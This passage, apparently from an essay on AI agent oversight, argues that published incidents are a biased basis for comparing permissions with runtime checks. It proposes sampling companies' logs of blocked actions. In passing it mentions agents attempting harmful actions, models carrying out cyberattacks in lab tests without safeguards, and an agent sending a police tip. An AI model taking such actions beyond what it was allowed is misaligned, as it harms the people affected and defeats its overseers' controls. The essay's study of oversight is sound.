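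Published cases also leave out the harm that controls prevented. Suppose that agents at many companies attempt 1,000 harmful actions. Permissions block 900, runtime checks block 60 of the remaining 100, and 40 cause harm. Newspapers report four of the 40. In all four, the agent had the access it needed and no check stopped it, even though permissions blocked 90% of all attempts and runtime checks blocked 60% of the rest. Because blocked actions never become incidents, the "yes" in every row of the table's second column is no evidence against permissions, and the lack of a successful runtime check in the published cases is no evidence against runtime oversight.

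Binance says it had already detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If Binance disclosed what stopped each one, those attacks would be more useful than the theft for comparing the two kinds of control.

The way incidents come to light creates another bias. The Binance theft was too large to hide. The AWS outage became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper, and Amazon says no customer had asked about it. The break-ins surfaced because a competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search transcripts that it happened to have kept. A company with poor logs could have had the same incidents and truthfully reported none. Published cases therefore overrepresent large losses and companies with good records, and probably underrepresent small mistakes, such as a wrong refund that no customer complained about.

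The laboratory tests were also unusual because Anthropic's models were told to carry out cyberattacks and ran without the safeguards that customers get. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The police tip is closer to what an office agent might do, since it involved a harmless assignment and a web form.

A fairer study would draw a random sample from companies' own logs of calls that permissions refused, calls that runtime checks blocked, and completed actions that staff later had to undo. Researchers could then judge how much harm each refused or blocked call would have done, and whether the other control would have caught it. Most refused calls are probably harmless mistakes, such as an agent trying to use a tool it doesn't have, so the sample would have to be large. Companies would also have to let outsiders read records of their failures, which few have any reason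 to do.
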